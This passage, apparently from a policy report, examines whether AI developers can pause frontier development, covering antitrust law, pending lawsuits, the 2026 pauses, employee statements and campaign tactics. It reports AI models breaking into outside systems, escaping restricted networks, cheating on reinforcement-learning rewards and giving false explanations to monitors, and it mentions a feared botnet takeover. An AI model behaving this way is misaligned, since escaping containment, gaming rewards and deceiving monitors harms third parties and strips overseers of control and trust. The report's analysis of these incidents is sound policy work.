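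Under the rule of reason, they would still have to persuade the court that safety counts as a justification. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous.

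Holland & Knight, an American law firm, also cites a 1990 case about lawyers in Washington, DC, who defended people too poor to pay. The lawyers had jointly stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. They could argue that better pay would mean better legal defence for poor people, but the Supreme Court still found the boycott illegal per se.

Both groups stood to earn more from their agreements. AI developers would give up their next product in a pause, but they too could become more profitable for a while, because they could spend less on training. Any lawyer suing over a pause would probably point to that potential profit.

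Felstead accepts that a court might treat AI differently. The possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have never bought anything from the developers, whereas the engineers' clients could have checked whom they were hiring. But a company's lawyers have to consider how much it could cost to test this in court. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government does not.

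If a court decided that a six-month pause had made ChatGPT worth 10% less than consumers paid for it, their loss would be $1.25 billion, based on consumer revenue of about $25 billion a year. US antitrust law triples damages, so OpenAI would owe $3.75 billion. It could probably survive that, but its business customers could sue as well.

European law raises a similar difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits and voids agreements between companies that restrict competition. A developer that sells in Europe would need a pact that satisfied both systems.

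### Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme

The legal risk depends heavily on how developers arrange a pause. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out one arrangement in 2023, while both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to build a biological weapon.
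2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing it, and does the same with similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models.
4. The developers find out why the model failed and add safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the models reach an agreed level of safety.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models they had already released and stop publishing related research. They couldn't restrict access to an open-weight model after its release, so Alaga and Schuett ask participants not to release the weights of frontier models. They also suggest making the test for restarting harder than the one that triggered the pause, so that work couldn't restart just because a model had narrowly passed.

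They don't say exactly what counts as failing, or how similar two models must be for a failure in one to stop work on the other. Both questions matter legally as well as technically. If "similar" is defined broadly, the scheme could stop a rival's harmless product, which would make it look more like a restraint on competition.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run the scheme. The table gives the antitrust risk of each, based on Felstead's analysis.

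| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each developer | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low | Any developer can carry on |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the developers | The developers themselves | High, and possibly illegal per se | A developer can pay the penalty and carry on |
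| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor | The auditor | Lower, but still serious | Developers must give one auditor great power |
| Required pausing | A law | A regulator | Very low | A legislature must pass it first |

Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising for the near term, though they want governments to require pausing eventually. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor, and the auditor would tell the others when a model failed a test. They hope a third party would reduce the antitrust problem but leave the legal analysis to specialists. Felstead finds this arrangement easier to defend than a direct agreement. But one company's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court could see the separate contracts as a single agreement.

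In 2000 a US federal appeals court upheld a finding that toy makers had conspired with each other, although each had made its deal with the retailer Toys "R" Us. Each had agreed to restrict what it sold to discount warehouse clubs on the understanding that its rivals would do the same. AI developers that signed with an auditor only because their rivals were signing too would be in a similar position.

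The mutual auditor is more practical now than in 2023, when Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation able to do the job, ARC Evals (now METR). By November 2026 METR had arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, though neither had given it the power to trigger a pause. The two companies have considered barring evaluators from working at more than one developer, which would rule out a mutual auditor.

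A legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust problem. A company that stops because the law orders it to stop hasn't conspired with anyone.

### Better checks, stronger evidence

Felstead points out that an effective voluntary pause needs firm commitments, notice when a model fails, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating. But all of these would help a plaintiff prove that competitors had made an agreement and what its terms were. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but the developers would have little reason to trust it.

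Punishing firms that refuse to join the pact would add to the antitrust risk, and Alaga and Schuett warn developers against it.

Without an agreement, verification may be easier to arrange than penalties. Holland & Knight notes that a developer can invite outside evaluators in without coordinating with its rivals, as Anthropic did. If METR reported publicly that Anthropic had begun no new pretraining since 1 January, OpenAI would learn this without the two companies communicating. But the report wouldn't commit Anthropic to holding off in February. Anthropic could make a public promise about its own plans and would look bad if it broke it, but OpenAI couldn't enforce the promise.

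### The September lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They subscribe to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all other US subscribers. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they claim the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's proposals on the day he published them.

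The plaintiffs say they want AI to be safe, but they argue that competitors can't "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This is close to the reasoning in the engineers' case. The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

They also trace the coordination to a July statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* attributes that statement to the leading AI companies. If it is the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, the signatories were employees, who usually can't bind their companies.

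The plaintiffs' case is hard to make from public posts alone. Amodei's essay didn't specify when or by how much the four companies would slow down, and Google kept releasing new models afterwards. Subscribers would struggle to show which product they had lost, or that a company had held it back because of a deal.

The case was still in its early stages in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and have a private arbitrator settle the dispute. The plaintiffs asked the judge on 27 October to refuse (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November, the judge had denied SpaceXAI's request to separate itself (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That ruling concerned how the case would proceed, not whether the companies made an illegal agreement.

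Even if the subscribers lose, their lawsuit is a warning to developers considering a real pact. The subscribers sued within a week over an essay and some posts of support. A signed pact with a start date and named inspectors would give plaintiffs much better evidence.

### The US government's position

Amodei anticipated the antitrust problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate safety discussions among AI companies, or at least to allow them by issuing a "narrow waiver". Altman replied that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. That is sound if he meant measures OpenAI could take by itself, but agreeing to a joint pause without an exemption would be legally risky.

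President Trump rejected a slowdown. He called warnings that AI would take over the world a "HOAX", and said the regulation AI companies were asking for could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". His administration wants American developers to stay ahead of China. On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police", so the administration was willing to support some joint commitments. But a voluntary accord doesn't protect a company from a private antitrust suit as an act of Congress could.

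After Amodei published his legislative proposals on 30 November, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called them "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. He argued that big developers could absorb the costs of compliance but companies making many small, specialised models could not. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, counters that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that people can download and alter. It adds that there were no new laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

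Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, told a Senate hearing that there was "no world" in which he would let "the most powerful companies in the history of the world" collaborate outside antitrust law, because they could use an exemption to stifle competition. His objection may be harder for campaigners to answer than Trump's. A serious accident might change the mind of someone who thinks AI risk is a hoax, but it wouldn't make the companies any less powerful.

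The politics may have shifted in November, when Democrats won control of Congress. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* reports that Democratic leaders have stressed the need to regulate AI and that Trump has expressed openness to more guardrails. A Congress that wanted regulation could order developers to pause, which would make an antitrust exemption unnecessary, though Trump could veto the bill.

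A smaller change could come from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. In 2026 they opened a public inquiry into how companies may collaborate with competitors, and several responses asked them to protect safety work among AI developers. Felstead wants new guidelines to say when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being illegal per se. Such guidelines would reassure developers about federal enforcement, but they wouldn't bind a judge, a state attorney general or the subscribers in California.

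Foreign governments would also have a say. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared Amodei's proposal to a club that had written its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei had openly said he wanted to widen the American lead over China, according to Tom's Hardware, so the Chinese government had little reason to encourage its companies to join.

### Should Congress grant an exemption?

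Existing antitrust exceptions don't cover a pause well. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives some protection to companies that do research together, including review under the rule of reason and, if they notify the government, a limit on damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for pacing agreements. The Act helps companies that share safety research, but a pause is an agreement to hold research back. The firm expects a court to be more lenient with developers that invest in safety together but each set their own development schedule.

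Felstead argues for a narrow mechanism for safety coordination, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion. He doesn't want a general exemption for AI developers because he thinks the industry's concentration is a concern. Alaga and Schuett note that other industries have received exemptions on matters of public importance. Without an exemption, lawyers might advise developers not to agree to stop, even if a dangerous model appeared and every developer privately wanted to.

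Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an antitrust exemption, calling the companies' request "a ruse". They favour structuring talks on AI safety within existing law until Washington provides real leadership. Developers can already share a method for testing models or warn each other about a security flaw without agreeing on when to release anything. Such talks wouldn't produce a pause unless each company then decided independently to stop.

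The suspicion that a pause could be a "ruse" has some basis. Alaga and Schuett themselves warn that a leading developer could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors, and a lagging developer might trigger one to catch up. A pause could also protect today's developers from newcomers.

Amodei's request is for a waiver for "certain kinds of safety conversations", but Holland & Knight points out that the coordination he has in mind could include limits on training compute, on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. A waiver that covered only conversations might leave the resulting agreement illegal. Extending it to the agreement would give the companies much more power than Amodei's phrase suggests.

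Congress could reduce these dangers by writing an exemption that covers only pauses triggered by an independent evaluator, expires after a few months and requires the developers to publish their agreement. The exemption could also leave price-fixing illegal, so that developers couldn't agree to keep prices up during a pause. These limits would answer much of Hawley's objection, though probably not enough to win his vote.

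### Can a campaign avoid the problem?

A campaign can ask five companies for the same thing without any of them agreeing with the others. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each developer then decides for itself under public pressure, because Section 1 applies only to agreements. Anthropic's six-week delay was a decision of this kind. American courts don't treat similar behaviour by competitors alone as proof of a conspiracy, so a rival could see Anthropic's delay and choose to do the same.

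Palm oil is the better precedent for antitrust purposes, because Wilmar and its competitors adopted separate policies. The soy traders acted through two trade associations that announced one rule for all their members, which would carry more antitrust risk for American AI developers. When the traders left the soy pact, Abiove, one of the associations, said that each company would be responsible for its own conservation commitments.

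Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers make their commitments without discussing them with each other. A company that finds a dangerous capability could warn its rivals without revealing its own plans to pause or urging them to pause. Amodei's September essay openly urged other companies to slow down, and it became the centre of the lawsuit. Campaigners could urge companies to pause instead. They don't compete with AI developers, and the Supreme Court held in 1982 that the Constitution protects peaceful boycotts for political change.

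Campaigners would need to be careful about carrying promises between companies. Suppose a group persuaded OpenAI to promise to stop if Anthropic did, took that promise to Anthropic and came back with a matching one. A court might treat the exchange as an agreement between the companies, as one did with the toy makers. Companies run the same risk if they promise in writing to stop when named rivals stop, even if they do so publicly.

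Anthropic has already come close to such a promise. In an essay published before Felstead's article, it said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A safer promise would not depend on a rival's decision. For example, a developer could promise not to begin its next training run until an outside evaluator had approved its safeguards.

The same caution applies to customers and suppliers. A bank can decide on its own to stop buying from a developer that keeps training. If several banks agreed to do so, the developer could accuse them of a collective boycott, as the Brazilian farmers accused the soy traders.

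Separate decisions are also much weaker than an agreement. Alaga and Schuett prefer their other three versions to this one, because public pressure may not outweigh money, prestige or national interest, and a single developer that carries on could cause severe harm. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused, because none could be confident that the others would. Developers might gain that confidence by asking each other, but their lawyers would advise against it.

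Some campaigners have tried to get a pause through the courts instead. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that the nonprofits accuse the companies of breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's property, including computers. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or releasing new models until safety measures catch up.

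An order like that would avoid much of the antitrust problem and would bind Meta, which hasn't endorsed pacing. But it seems unlikely, because the judge would have to halt a large part of five companies' business, mainly to prevent harm that hasn't happened yet. A settlement would be easier to get, but if the five companies negotiated it together, a subscriber could challenge it as another agreement to slow down.

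## What has made AI companies pause so far?

Escaped models and worrying test results caused most of the pauses by AI companies in 2026. The US government forced one, and no company has said that it paused because of an outside campaign. The pauses were short and partial. OpenAI halted training twice, for about 25 days in total, whereas campaigners had asked for six months in 2023. Employees have probably had more influence than protesters, though the employees' main public statement asked for the means to slow down later rather than an immediate stop.

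### Letters, protests and hunger strikes

No AI laboratory paused in response to the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. Google announced in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched xAI in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time, but he did not call this a pause, and he criticised the letter for lacking technical detail.

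PauseAI has protested outside AI companies since 2023, sometimes demanding less than a pause. In June 2025 its members gathered at Google DeepMind's London office and accused Google of releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without promptly publishing the safety information it had promised. About 60 British parliamentarians later supported the complaint. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and the model stayed on sale. Stop AI, a smaller group that wants a permanent ban on AI more capable than people, has blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco offices. Police arrested several protesters there, but OpenAI continued its work.

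In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and demanded that the company stop its race towards more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began another outside Google DeepMind a few days later. They asked only that Demis Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing frontier models if the other leading companies did the same. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about 30 days. Neither company did what the strikers asked.

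These campaigns pressured developers directly, without a major corporate customer like McDonald's to work through. The small protests outside developers' offices didn't threaten sales either. They may still have influenced employees and politicians, and in his September essay Amodei traces the idea of slowing AI back to the 2023 letter. But nobody has measured that influence, and three years passed between the letter and the first real pauses.

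### The pauses of 2026

Early in 2026, AI companies seemed to be moving away from pausing. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models' abilities outgrew its ability to control them. It withdrew that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

In April Anthropic held back its finished Mythos model. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of unfixed security flaws in common software, and that Anthropic shared it only with selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic restricted who could use Mythos but didn't stop training other models.

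The US government then intervened. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. This is the only case in which two rival developers held back models at about the same time for the same reason, and neither did so voluntarily.

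OpenAI's first halt came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped its frontier models from running code inside its research computers, or using tools there that could reach the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the company's next steps to its decision on 7 August that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out which abilities call for which safeguards.

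On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold, and OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the run restarted on 28 August. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and to monitor more of what its models did. It estimated that the monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

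Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's pause. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that, in a review of 141,000 test runs, it had found that Claude had broken into three organisations during security tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic appears to have been responding to its own incident, not to OpenAI's pause.

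OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and suspended their use of tools. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted systems, and some reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed on 1 October. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found further flaws in a separate review and said they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

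While that pause was under way, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers, and the model had also done badly in tests. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards, on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026).

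Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks, announced on 30 November, is the only one of these pauses to affect pretraining. Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic moved more than 100 extra employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety projects and reported fixing over 18,000 security issues in its systems.

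| Pause | Length | What stopped | What continued | Cause | Did rivals follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | Not stated | General release of Mythos | Use by selected companies | Internal test | No |
| Anthropic, early summer | Several weeks | Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Its other models | Government | The government made OpenAI delay GPT-5.6 |
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research, products | Incident and internal test | No |
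| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks | Outside cyber evaluations, riskier training environments | Other training, products | Incident | No |
| OpenAI, September | 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Products | Incident | No |
| OpenAI, from late September | Seven weeks until GPT-6.2 | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later models | Internal test and staff | No |
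| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller research projects, products | No single trigger; staff concern possible | No |

The causes in the table are mainly the companies' explanations, and these companies would rather credit their own caution than admit to giving in to protesters. But the timing of the OpenAI halts supports the company's explanations, since each halt came soon after an incident. An escaped model also gives a company an immediate reason to stop, because it can break into other firms' systems and expose its developer to lawsuits. The dangers campaigners describe, by contrast, mostly lie in the future.

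Written thresholds may have helped as well. OpenAI had defined "Critical" before Astra existed, so its staff didn't have to argue from scratch about whether the model was dangerous enough to justify a delay. But companies can change or drop their own thresholds. Anthropic had dropped its pause promise in February, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the Preparedness Framework once its models approached the top level. OpenAI says the new version will cover training as well as release, which would make it stricter.

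### What employees asked for in July

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatures soon after it appeared on 28 July. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) later counted 1,386.

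The statement makes no demand of the employers, so their leaders could sign it too. Amodei did, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios. The statement is therefore better evidence that people at rival companies can organise around a common request than that employees forced their bosses to do anything, for which it is weak evidence. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped the employees. A campaign that wants to influence developers may get further by helping their employees than by protesting outside their offices.

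The signatories disagree about what they want. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Joshua Achiam said he didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panicked response to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, wants companies to start designing the tools before the government gets involved.

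Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who spoke to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one. Campaigners can therefore say that more than a thousand insiders think a slowdown may become necessary, but not that they support stopping now.

Fortune (2026), reporting on a resignation in September, says that OpenAI and Anthropic paused training partly in response to employees' growing concern. The order of events suggests that employees played a smaller role in OpenAI's pause. OpenAI restricted its research models immediately after the Hugging Face incident, about a week before the statement, and its August announcement mentions the incident and Astra but not the statement. Employees may still have influenced how long the pause lasted or OpenAI's decision to announce it.

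### Resignations and calls to stop training

Several researchers have left AI companies in protest. One resigned from OpenAI in February, citing ethical concerns, and an Anthropic researcher announced the same week that he was leaving, partly to write poetry (Axios, *AI insiders are sounding the alarm*, 2026). Neither departure led to a pause.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September had more effect on public debate. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all" before 2030, and that executives expressed more fear in private than in the press. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Coxon also urged other employees to rethink their work (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*, 2026).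 Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days later, but he may already have been planning it, and he gives other reasons for its timing in the essay.

By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further than the July statement. Some employees thought the safety problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside the two companies. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reported that a third group discussed keeping future models for internal use.

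The sources described two technical problems. More capable models are better at cheating on the tests that earn them rewards in reinforcement learning. The most advanced models also show less of the written reasoning that researchers check for cheating, and sometimes give false explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

We can't tell from an anonymous newspaper report how many employees want training to stop. Two dozen sources are a small fraction of the workforce, and worried employees have more reason to contact a journalist. Some employees suggested keeping models internal as a compromise, but Anthropic responded that this doesn't make a model safe. That objection is fair, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face from inside a test.

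Anthropic announced its pretraining delay six days after the article appeared, but the publicity can't have caused the delay, because a spokesperson had already mentioned it to Mills. The same worries inside the company might have caused it, and this is the strongest case for employee influence on a pause in training. Anthropic hasn't confirmed that those worries played a role.

Employees who speak out can also get politicians involved. After the article, Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*).

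### Could employees do what McDonald's did?

Employees at AI companies know much more about the product than McDonald's did. Researchers can see a model cheat on a test, while McDonald's had to phone conservation groups to check whether Greenpeace's report was accurate. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace, and developers compete fiercely to hire them.

But McDonald's risked very little by pressing Cargill, because it could go on selling chicken while Cargill changed its suppliers. A researcher who refuses to train a model might lose a well-paid job, and some researchers hold shares that would lose value in a long pause. If researchers quit to join a rival, much as QuitGPT's supporters moved their subscriptions to Claude, they would slow one company but speed up another.

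One proposed solution is a conditional pledge. Researchers would promise to stop working on making AI more capable for a set number of months, but only if enough of their peers at frontier developers promised the same. They could take leave, walk out, or do only safety research at work. A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, so signatories would know when the walk-out was near.

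The condition removes the fear of acting alone, which is the main obstacle in an assurance game. It also lets people sign without an immediate sacrifice, so the number of signatories would be weaker evidence of commitment than a walk-out, though stronger than a letter. The organisers would need to confirm that signatories worked at these companies without revealing their identities to their employers. Some signatories would also risk more than others. A foreign worker in the US on an H-1B visa who lost their job would usually have 60 days to find another sponsor.

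The walk-out would probably be strongest at the most cautious companies, because worried researchers tend to work there. If Anthropic's staff left for six months and Meta's stayed, Meta could catch up. The proposal therefore includes Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but Chinese researchers would face greater scrutiny from their government for joining.

Employees may also lose leverage over time. Anthropic said in June that Claude already wrote most of the code added to the company's systems. AI companies still need people to decide what to build and to run large training jobs, so a walk-out in 2026 would hurt them. It might hurt much less once AI can do most of that work.

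### The executives' statements

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought that even an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic's six-week delay is between 6% and 12% of that extra time.

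The essay proposed that companies let evaluators work inside them, that democratic governments and industry coordinate to limit the pace of AI development, and that the US then seek agreement with other governments, including China's. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed the general direction the same day. Later that month, Altman told the UN Security Council that nobody should train an AI system without a strong case that it would remain under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. The same article cites a Washington Post report that the leading companies kept releasing advanced models anyway.

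On 30 November Amodei called for a law, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Under his proposal, companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Regulators could block training and internal use as well as release, which goes further than the scheme he proposed in June. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself. He presented Anthropic's delay as a first voluntary step towards these rules.

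OpenAI published its own essay that day, credited to Altman, Brockman and the company. It asked for shared standards based on two principles, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. The first was that limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people should change as confidence in safety methods grows. The second was that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new level of capability, starting with evidence that people can still monitor the models. OpenAI announced no new pause, but said it had paused in September at "a real competitive cost" and without knowing whether other companies had similar standards.

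Both companies accept that they might have to stop under some conditions, and they have said so more clearly than any soy trader did before Greenpeace's campaign. But they were describing rules that would apply to every company. In the meantime, they have paused only when they judged it necessary themselves or when the US government made them hold models back.

### Are the companies protecting themselves?

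On the day of the September endorsements, David Sacks wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic did not take up his challenge to slow down on their own, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (Berkowitz).

The charge is based on the cost of complying with safety rules. If a required audit cost $20 million a year, it would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion, but 20% of the revenue of a startup that earns $100 million. Startups might give up, leaving the large developers with fewer competitors and a reputation for responsibility.

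Berkowitz suggests a different motive, that the companies may be putting safety first in public to avoid a harsher crackdown, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's push to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. This motive should concern campaigners more, because politicians might adopt the companies' milder proposals and consider the matter settled.

Some details of Amodei's proposal are hard to reconcile with regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey the new rules. A company seeking protection would normally ask for a federal law that overrides state laws and shields it from lawsuits. A law could also exempt small developers by applying only above a compute threshold, as Amodei's June proposal did.

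A limit on capability would also restrain the leaders first. If OpenAI had to stop at a certain level while it proved its safeguards, smaller rivals could keep improving until they reached it. That would shrink the leaders' advantage, unless the cost of proving safeguards kept the rivals out.

The pauses partly meet Sacks's challenge. Anthropic gave up at least six weeks of pretraining before any law required it, although it did so 11 weeks after the challenge. Coxon's resignation is also evidence against the idea that the companies invented the danger to promote themselves. He wrote that the fears were "not a marketing stunt" as he was leaving the company that would have benefited from one.

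None of this proves that the rules would be good, since an executive can sincerely fear AI and still propose a law that suits his company. Mowshowitz, who supports much of the proposal, doubts that mandatory tests and audits would have any force unless the law said what happens when a company fails them. Without specified consequences, the large developers could pay for the audits and carry on as before, while some smaller competitors could not afford them.

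## What smaller commitment could a campaign win?

A campaign would be most likely to succeed by asking a developer to let outside evaluators report whether the developer has begun training a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI already give outside evaluators access for other purposes, so this would add little to what they already do. A campaign might also win public incident reports, written conditions for pausing, or a short wait before a developer uses a new model to help build its successor. One company could adopt any of these without its rivals. But AI companies have an uneven record of keeping promises, especially vague ones.

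### The case for a precise demand

A 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people write about AI risk, argued that AI safety groups should copy the corporate campaigns of other movements, especially those for farm animals. One reply was that AI campaigners had no demand precise enough to make. Egg campaigners could give a company a one-sentence pledge to sign, but people worried about AI disagreed about what such a pledge should say.

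A precise demand lets a company work out what agreeing will cost and know when the campaign will end. It also lets campaigners prove that the company has broken its word. But a precise demand doesn't put enough pressure on a company by itself. The hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind in 2025 wanted a single public statement from Demis Hassabis, which would have required little of him, and they didn't get it. Greenpeace also had a simple demand, but McDonald's helped it press the soy traders to agree.

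### Cage-free eggs

American egg farms have long kept most of their hens in wire cages, where each bird typically has less floor space than a sheet of paper. From about 2015, animal welfare groups persuaded hundreds of companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens, in many cases by 2025. McDonald's said it would switch entirely to cage-free eggs in the United States and Canada within ten years, and it reached the target in the United States about two years early.

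McDonald's cage-free egg pledge named the product, the standard, the places and the date. Auditors could visit a farm and see whether it had cages. Cage-free eggs cost more to produce, but McDonald's could still sell the same breakfast. Walmart's 2016 pledge was looser because it depended on supply, affordability and customer demand. As 2025 approached, Walmart was far from its target.

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups, reported in 2025 that companies had fulfilled 92% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2024. That figure gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a large supermarket and leaves out the many big American pledges due in 2025. By 2025, around 40% of American laying hens were cage-free, up from roughly a tenth when the main pledges began, and state laws against cages account for part of the rise.

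The groups kept working after companies signed. They published lists of firms that had not reported progress, asked firms that were late for new dates, and resumed protests against some that refused to give one. An AI campaign would need money and staff for the same work, possibly for years.

### The White House promises of 2023

AI companies have already made many voluntary promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from 15 of them, including to test models before release and protect them from theft. Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence that each company had kept its promises.

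Two researchers scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Meta scored 67%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13%.

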